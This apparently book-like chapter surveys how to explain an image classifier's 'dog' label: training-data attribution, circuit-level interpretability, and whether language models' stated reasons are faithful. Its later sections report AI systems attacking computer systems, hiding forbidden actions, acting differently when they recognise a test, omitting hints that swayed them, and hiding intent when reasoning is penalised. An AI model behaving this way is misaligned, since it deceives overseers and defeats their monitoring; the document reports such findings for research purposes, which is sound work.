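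A network may still give a photograph the same label after its nearest neighbours are removed from the training set, because many other photographs support that label. *Datamodels* (2022) measured how many. The researchers trained a huge number of networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 and fitted a simple sum that predicted each test result from the training photographs used. For about half of the test photographs, removing 250 or fewer carefully chosen training photographs out of 50,000 was enough to make networks get the label wrong. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The photographs with the largest effects also looked like the test photograph, so in practice a label often does depend on similar photographs. But a faithful account of which photographs a label depends on may have to list 250 of them.

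### A good answer to another question

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes, but their network had only about 2,600 weights.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In a 50-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings was about 0.2. For two photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

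The retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test photograph changed enough to obscure the effect of removing a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch arises because retraining and influence functions measure different things. A network retrained from scratch may end up with quite different weights, whichever photograph is left out. Influence functions predict much more accurately what would happen if somebody adjusted the trained network to do worse on one training photograph while keeping its weights and other outputs about the same.

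This is a good defence of using the method to find mislabelled photographs, which is one of its main uses. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the label would have been "wolf" without a certain photograph in the collection. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

### Training involves chance

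Tracing a label to particular photographs is difficult partly because training usually starts from random weights and uses the photographs in a random order, so the same photographs can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In one of the paper's small experiments, removing one training point shifted the average output more than removing any other. Removing a different point barely moved the average but made the outputs vary much more.

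Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) instead fix all the random choices and ask how one particular model would have turned out. Their method works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how fast the loss changes as each training example counts for slightly more or less. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, their predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

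So the claim that nobody can trace a neural network's output to its training data is out of date, at least for networks of this size. But the method's predictions get worse as more data is removed, and it requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Tracing each output also takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing needed by tracing mixtures of several outputs at once and estimating the individual results from them, which loses some accuracy.

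Better estimates won't make all the methods agree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a model simple enough for exact calculation and still got different rankings of the training examples when they changed the question. Ranking examples by the effect of one small step of extra training on each gave a list that had almost nothing in common with ranking them by the effect of slightly changing each one's weight and letting the model settle again. They also showed that a similarity score can exactly answer a question about dependence, though few people who ask why an animal was called a dog have that question in mind. The score gives the effect of one small training step that raises the model's output for the old example, whatever that example's label.

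These questions are easier to answer for a model than for a person. If a woman says an animal looks like her neighbour's spaniel, nobody can raise her again without the spaniel to see whether she would still call the animal a dog.

### Sarah and Claire

Companies also use past examples to explain decisions about people. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested how fair such explanations seem. In one of their invented cases, a computer refuses a driver called Sarah the cheapest car insurance. The insurer tells her the decision was based on thousands of similar cases, such as that of Claire, a previous customer. Claire was about Sarah's age, drove about as far each month, sometimes broke the speed limit and did a quarter of her driving at night. She had an accident the following year.

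Binns and colleagues compared this with three other styles of explanation. One listed how strongly each factor had counted for or against the customer. Another, the counterfactual style, stated how much each factor would have had to differ to change the outcome. The third gave statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation. Philosophers have since used the four styles to argue for equal standards for people and machines.

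Among 325 people who each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles for the same decision, and the explanation citing a similar customer did worst. They rated it below the counterfactual style on whether the process was fair and the factors appropriate, and in loan cases on whether the applicant deserved the outcome. They sometimes rated it below the other two styles as well. Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so the ratings measure how the explanations came across, not whether they were faithful.

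In interviews, people objected to judging one person by another. One pointed out that an employee might do well even though a similar employee had done badly. Another said that a lender should look at whether an applicant could repay the loan, not at other people who couldn't.

Yet lawyers argue from similar cases all the time, and few people find it insulting. A judge who relies on an older case has to say which facts it shares with the new one and why those facts matter, and the losing side can argue that some other fact makes its case different. This meets Goodman's demand that we specify the respect in which two things are alike. Sarah's insurer, by contrast, lists several facts about Claire without saying which of them counted, so Sarah can't tell whether it made any difference that her only accident wasn't her fault.

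A precedent also has authority, in that a court may have to follow an earlier ruling because another court made it. Claire's accident is only one piece of evidence about risk, and with thousands of other customers in the data, Sarah's price would probably have been the same without it. When a doctor mentions an earlier patient, that case is also only evidence, but it is good evidence if she can say what the two patients have in common, such as a mutation that a drug targets.

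The judge's reasons might not be faithful, because she may have decided first and found the precedent afterwards. But her ruling is a justification, and other lawyers can check it against the law without knowing how she reached it. One participant seemed to draw a similar distinction. She said that in court she would argue that nobody knew the man's circumstances, but that he deserved the outcome given how the computer model worked.

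If the insurer told Sarah which past cases her price depended on, she could have better grounds for a challenge. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) look for the smallest set of training examples whose labels would have to change to reverse a decision. For the simple two-label models they studied, that set was always less than 2% of the training data. If some of those records turned out to be wrong, Sarah would have a real complaint.

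The insurer could also name the fact that mattered, as a judge does, for example that driving at night raised the price for both women. Sarah could then dispute how much she drives at night, or do less of it. But if the insurer can tell her this, it hardly needs to mention Claire.

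## A dog detector taken apart neuron by neuron

Training photographs affect a label only by changing the network's weights, so another way to explain the label is to work out what the weights do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by studying the parts of a network. If they succeeded completely, they could give a design-level explanation of the label "dog" in terms of those parts.

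In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for circuits in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. A circuit is a group of connected units, called neurons, that together compute an identifiable feature. InceptionV1 has no label for dogs in general, but it has to tell apart about a hundred breeds, and many of its neurons respond to dogs or parts of dogs.

### A curve detector built by hand

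The circuit they understood best detects curves and isn't specific to dogs. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover every angle.

These neurons get most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each crude detector to each later one, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the picture. When the two detectors are tuned to the same angle, the large positive weights form a curve, with weights near zero or slightly negative on either side. The later neuron therefore responds most when the crude detector responds all along that curve. When the two are tuned to opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

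Olah and colleagues tested this account in seven ways. Four of the tests treat the neuron much as a neuroscientist treats a cell in an animal's visual system:

- They adjusted an image to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the result was full of curves.
- They looked up the ImageNet photographs that it responded to most, and found curves at the expected angle.
- They drew artificial curves. The neuron responded only near its own angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
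- They rotated photographs that it responded to. Its response faded, and the neuron for the next angle took over.

The other three tests use the weights. Olah and colleagues could read a method for detecting curves from the neuron's incoming weights. They also found that the later neurons it sends signals to respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves. Finally, they set all the weights of a new curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the method, and it behaved much like the original.

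The photographs are the weakest evidence, because a photograph with a curve in it also contains many other things. The rebuilt detector is much better evidence, since nobody can choose hundreds of weights from a vague idea of what a neuron does. Still, the rebuilt detector only shows that the method is enough to detect curves. The original detector might also do something else, and Olah and colleagues admit that it has many small weights whose role they don't understand.

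### Dogs facing left and dogs facing right

The dog-head circuit runs through four layers. In the first three, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

A small invented version shows what the inhibition does. Each pathway starts with a score for how well the eyes, fur and snout are arranged for its direction. It subtracts the other pathway's score and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The final neuron adds the two pathways' outputs.

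| Picture | Score for a left-facing head | Score for a right-facing head | Final neuron | Final neuron without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog facing right | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Jumble of eyes, fur and snouts | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

With the inhibition, the final neuron responds to both dogs and ignores the jumble. Without it, the jumble gets a stronger response than either dog. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so elaborate, because the network could have just learned to respond to any mixture of eyes, fur and snout. (A dog looking straight at the camera might do badly in the invented version. The real network also has more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.)

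There is less evidence for this circuit than for the curves. Olah and colleagues generated an image that strongly activates the final neuron, and looked at the photographs it responds to most. Both were consistent with the neuron detecting a dog's head. They also found that neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. They planned to edit the weights and see whether the circuit changed as expected, but did not do so. The last column of the table imitates that test.

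They also describe a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars. Its weights make it respond most to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. This can be checked too, since the neuron should respond only weakly to an upside-down car. They expected another car detector in the next layer, but the car signal went to several neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs. They concluded that the network was saving neurons by storing unrelated features in the same ones, which they called superposition. This would do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

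The researchers say this work covered only a small part of one vision model. A follow-up article catalogued the features in the model's first five layers. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, these layers go from raw pixels to simple shapes, eyes and crude detectors for very small heads. InceptionV1 has about a dozen layers when counted the same way. Neither article follows a photograph from its pixels to the name of a breed.

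### What would make this an explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be about the model itself and to refer to things that exist in it. "Spaniels have drooping ears" fails because it is about dogs. The simple sum that LIME fits to a classifier's outputs may also fail, because its terms needn't match anything inside the classifier.

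The explanation must also be causal and mechanistic, giving the steps by which one thing in the network causes the next. "The drooping ears raised the dog score" gives a cause without the steps, and so does tracing the label to a training photograph.

Finally, the explanation must be open to refutation. The account of the two pathways would be wrong if cutting the inhibition made no difference to the response to the jumbled picture, whereas the claim that "this neuron has something to do with dogs" is compatible with almost any result.

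Several explanations could meet all these requirements, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss how to choose between them in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They collect explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for example, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for the same facts. For the final neuron in the table, "it responds to dog heads" is simpler than the two-pathway explanation, but the longer explanation is more accurate about the jumble and suggests an experiment.

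One objection is that the virtues can conflict, and it isn't clear how to trade one off against another. Simplicity is especially awkward, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still needs a clear definition of it. Preferring simple explanations can also mislead people when the true cause isn't simple, as with the baseball made of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their approach relies on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand what is going on inside these networks.

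### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2020, a neuron in InceptionV1 gave reason to doubt this conjecture. Olah and colleagues had found that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If many neurons have several unrelated meanings, circuits become very hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to describe the first network's activity as a combination of cleaner features. The results were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature that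 seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons for a bad reason, because the famous examples of neurons with unrelated meanings were mistakes. After seeing the images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times, Cammarata spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common and saw a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata later clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

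The V-shape theory is a better explanation than the list of cats and cars because it covers cases that weren't on the list. It also rules things out, so a strong response to snail shells would count against it. The connection between a V shape and cat legs is less obvious.

Cammarata also retracted the claim that the network stores the car signal in dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron should read the signal back out, and none does. According to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *I Can See Everything*, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. There is an obvious reason for a car signal to go to such a neuron.

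The dog-head circuit could contain the same kind of mistake. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared feature of cats and cars by generating an image that strongly activated the neuron and seeing whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in it. They used the same method to identify the dog-head neuron. They didn't misread the weights in either case, but the names given to neurons in a circuit diagram can still be wrong. The dog-head neuron could respond to something more general that dog heads usually have, which is a good reason to do the experiments that edit the weights.

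Network design also affects how easy the neurons are to interpret. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Later design improvements, with the same network size and training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. This helps people building new classifiers, but it doesn't explain the labels of a classifier already in use.

### Does a neuron have one meaning?

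Most of the argument since October has been about language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

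A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL interpretable. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata now puts its figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

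Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, which removes one reason for preferring the autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Cammarata also works, concludes that neurons can be described briefly and that researchers can predict when they will respond.

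Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what makes a neuron respond and what it contributes to the output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases.

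It is debatable whether "John" is one meaning here or two people who share a name. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a similar complaint about Cammarata's essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. If a description can stretch to cover each new image or sentence that activates the neuron, it lacks Deutsch's virtue of being hard to vary, and the high percentages are less impressive.

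Nanda also doubts that studying neurons one by one can guarantee a complete understanding. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which partly supports Nanda's doubt. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the explanation was still readable, though long.

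Even Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect single neurons to be enough. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, describes vision models that represent a rabbit across several dimensions of the network's activity, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam expects researchers to need several tools for different parts of a network.

The dispute seems to have moved in favour of neurons, and researchers now have good grounds to try reading a neuron before they replace it with something else. They can learn much less from the figures about how thousands of readable neurons combine to produce one label, which a full explanation of "dog" must also cover.

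### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its main goal. The team had aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now favours research that is likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.

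Some of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and the team has to investigate why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who rely on reading it may miss more. The other reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

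Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem, but subtracting the model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another had worked.

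Although a full account may still be possible, two leading teams, with better access to their own models than anyone else, decided that they could answer their most pressing questions without one. Those questions are narrower than "how does this network work?" and more like the contrastive questions that people ask about a label.

Single neurons can be useful for such work without a full map. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used them to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained for the job. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

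### "Because the dog detector fired"

Suppose researchers could name every neuron in an image classifier and explain every connection. Would that satisfy someone who pointed at the photograph of the grey animal and asked why the classifier called it a dog?

The top level of the account would be disappointing, since "because the dog-head neurons responded" is only slightly more informative than "because it looked like a dog". Molière mocked a similar explanation through a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The next level down is more informative because it covers the eyes, fur and snout and how they have to be arranged. A few levels further down, the explanation consists of curves and edges at particular angles, and most people lose interest before it gets that detailed.

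The complete account would also include far more than the question asks about. Much of the dog-head circuit may respond to wolves as well, and those parts wouldn't explain why the label isn't "wolf", just as fur and four legs wouldn't. To explain that, somebody would have to find where in the network the evidence for the two labels diverges.

Researchers can do this without a complete account. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a map of how an image network distinguishes woks from frying pans. Much of the map was as expected, since woks are rounder and deeper, but the network also counted noodles as evidence for a wok. The researchers predicted from this that noodles in the corner of a picture would mislead the network, and they did 45% of the time. This short explanation shows why the network chose one label rather than the other. The researchers found it by examining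 the inside of the network, and it held up when they tested the network's behavior.

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) observes that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is not very helpful even to experts, whereas "the floppy ear detector fired" means something to anyone. The second description depends on someone naming the neuron correctly, which is harder than it seemed in 2020.

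"The floppy ear detector fired" is nearly the same explanation as a person's "the animal has drooping ears". A pet owner who asks out of curiosity will probably be equally happy with either. But an engineer can switch the detector off, run the photograph again and see whether the label changes to "wolf". If it does, the explanation about the detector is faithful as well as convincing. Nobody can run that experiment on a person, and some philosophers use this difference to argue that we should hold machines to a higher standard.

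A full circuit account is therefore most useful to people who ask about the classifier as a whole rather than a single photograph. A developer who has to repair a classifier needs to know which connection to change and what else the change will break. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier ever relies on snow, or on a surname, can't test every possible input, but would learn a lot from a list of everything that feeds into the score. Developers and auditors can also use the account to check the short answers that everyone else gets.

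## Language models that state their own reasons

A vision-language model is a network that takes in pictures and text and answers in words. Someone who wants to know why it labelled the grey animal "dog" can ask it, and will probably get an answer about drooping ears and a collar. This is as easy to follow as a person's explanation, and much like one. But the network learned to write from text in which people explain things, so it could produce a sentence about ears whether or not the ears affected the label.

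### How a model adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest examples of a false self-explanation comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. They built a substitute for the network out of features that are easier to interpret than its neurons, then tracked how those features influenced one another.

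They found two calculations running side by side. One was rough and combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits. The network had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Neither calculation is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

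When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

The model's answer is a valid justification, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is a false explanation of how the model got that result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happens because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own internal methods for doing them, without such guidance. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method.

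The substitute copies the network imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They did test the last-digit calculation, though. In a list of academic references, the model had to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 to complete the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model gave the year as 1998.

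A model that writes out its steps before answering may or may not use them. Anthropic found that when a Claude model wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active. When the task was the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

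### Hints that change the answer

These examples show that a model's account of itself can be false. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway models without appearing in their reasoning.

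The method is much like the stocking experiment, but it can reveal more about individual cases. Researchers can put the same question to a model with and without the hint, in separate conversations, and see whether the answer changes. The comparison isn't quite conclusive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to identical inputs. A few of the changes might therefore have happened without the hint.

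The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to Young, when hints had influenced the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The working that left out the hint was longer on average, so, as in the photograph swap, more detail did not indicate a more faithful explanation.

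Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Among about 10,000 answers that a hint had changed, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean very little.

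What users learn about a model's reasons also depends on whether they read its working or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The model mentioned the hint only in its working in 55.4% of cases, in both the working and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

The evidence for concealment is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers searched for keywords, which might also appear in working where the model dismisses the hint. Final answers also tend to be shorter than the working, with less room to mention anything. Still, someone who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

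Training models to write more acceptable reasoning can make them hide their intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning had this effect and did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

### Birds, blond hair and red apples

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested the reasons models give for labelling photographs. In one task, models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, and some birds appeared against the wrong background. In another, the models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, which is more common among the women in the collection than the men. The models did worse on birds with the wrong background, and on blond men and non-blond women.

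All the models cited the background as a reason for the bird's label in a significant share of cases. None gave gender as a reason for the hair label, though many mentioned the person's gender in their reasoning.

In a third task, models had to say which of two objects was closer to the camera. An object's position on the left or right and the thickness of the box drawn around it affected some models' answers, but the models hardly ever mentioned either in their reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models mention an influence when it seems reasonable to rely on it, which also fits the shoppers in the stocking experiment.

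Like the stocking experiment, the bird and hair results can't show what decided any particular label, because the researchers compared different photographs.

A model that mentions a misleading influence is not necessarily better at resisting it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colours of polygons in 50 pictures that it had got right without hints. When they added marks to the picture that suggested a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times, but only 6 explanations mentioned neither hint.

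The model was now wrong almost every time, but counting only its unexplained errors would make it look much improved. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the written hint and left out the marks, an influence that had usually been enough by itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had failed to detect the marks or only failed to report them. Results for other models varied, but asking models to give evidence and acknowledge any hints didn't reliably reduce errors.

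Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, gave people and models outline drawings of objects such as apples, each partly coloured in, and asked what colour each object was. They also asked for a rule stating how much of an object has to be red for it to count as red.

The 173 people didn't follow their own rules very well. Those who stated a rule first said 60% on average, but they switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. Those who stated a rule afterwards said 52% but had switched at 26%. Nemitz and colleagues still call people faithful, because people tend to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, and because over 80% of their answers fitted the lower thresholds. This seems generous, because the overestimates in earlier research were only 10% to 20%, too small to explain the gap between 33% and 60%. A threshold worked out from people's answers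 is also bound to fit those answers fairly well.

The comparison between objects and plain shapes is better evidence that people and models differ. People followed their rules about as closely for an apple as for a pentagon, but the models were less faithful to theirs when the object had a usual colour. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of such cases. In one, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". It can't have misjudged the colouring by much, because its estimates were accurate when the researchers asked for them separately. The gap between objects and shapes was only 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 25 to 32 for the other four models.

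### Macbeth buys a flat

In most of these studies, a model could give a plausible reason without any information about what had affected its answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was buying a flat, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If Macbeth's weight for floor area was −80, a larger floor area counted heavily against a flat. The characters chose by adding up the weighted attributes, as in the textbook method for choosing a home.

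Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples never included the weights. They then had the models make new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

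Next, in separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making one of these choices and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without giving the choice, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their decisions. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, served as the outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had wanted, and their guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01.

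The researchers then trained the models to report their weights more accurately by showing them the correct ones for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on. For these, a model had to rely on what its earlier training implied about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

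| Preferences | Model | Correlation before training to report | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Taught | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not taught | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Not taught | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement therefore carried over to preferences that the researchers hadn't put into the model. But the study tested only choices between options with five attributes. The results for new characters are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since the model might have used common sense about cereal both to make the choices and to guess the weights well.

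Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the people who chose between homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, and suggest that the two are about equally accurate. They give the best human correlation as about 0.80, though one of the studies of homes found 0.86. The two studies used much the same method, but there are several reasons not to put the numbers side by side:

- Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, so it didn't matter if one person gave higher ratings overall than another. Plunkett and colleagues put all 500 weights into one calculation, where such differences do matter. When Morris and colleagues analysed everyone together, the relationship was somewhat weaker, with standardised slopes of 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films.
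- About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which made their reports easy to get right. The characters' random weights hardly ever allowed this.
- People had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, whereas the models had no choices to look back on.
- Nobody trained the people to report their weights. The fairer comparison is with the models before that training, and their correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 are well below the human averages for homes and close to the 0.57 for films.

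The study shows that a language model's report about a decision can contain information that an outsider's guess lacks. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Teaching a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, without introspection.

### Do language models look inward?

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state it describes. The model can't have inferred that state from its own earlier output, and must have registered it internally before putting it into words. A model that correctly calls itself a language model doesn't meet this standard if it only learned to say so in training.

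To test for introspection, researchers directly alter a model's internal activity and see whether it can report the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model reads nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers disturb its activity during one of the sentences and ask it which one. OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

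The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can find the altered sentence without any broad ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues trained a very simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activity just before it answered, and the classifier was right 99.1% of the time. It already got 98.3% early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses, and it got 37.2% even when the network's weights were still random. The model's own score also fell to 37.7% when the disturbance entered the network a few layers later.

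*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that in such experiments models detect only that something is unusual, which needn't involve monitoring their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It changed the models' hidden activity while keeping the visible text the same, and found that their reports causally depended on the change. Both could be right, because a report might depend on an internal change and still convey only that something was unusual.

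*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers predicted them better than other models could. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same computations to make a decision and to report on it. In the paper's experiments, models learned to make good decisions long before they learned to report on them faithfully, and the faithful reports then appeared suddenly. So a model can be good at a task, such as adding 36 and 59, well before it can explain how it does it.

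None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell that drooping ears made it answer "dog". Finding a large artificial disturbance in one of nine sentences is probably much easier than picking out one of the many causes of an ordinary label.

### Checking the answer about the ears

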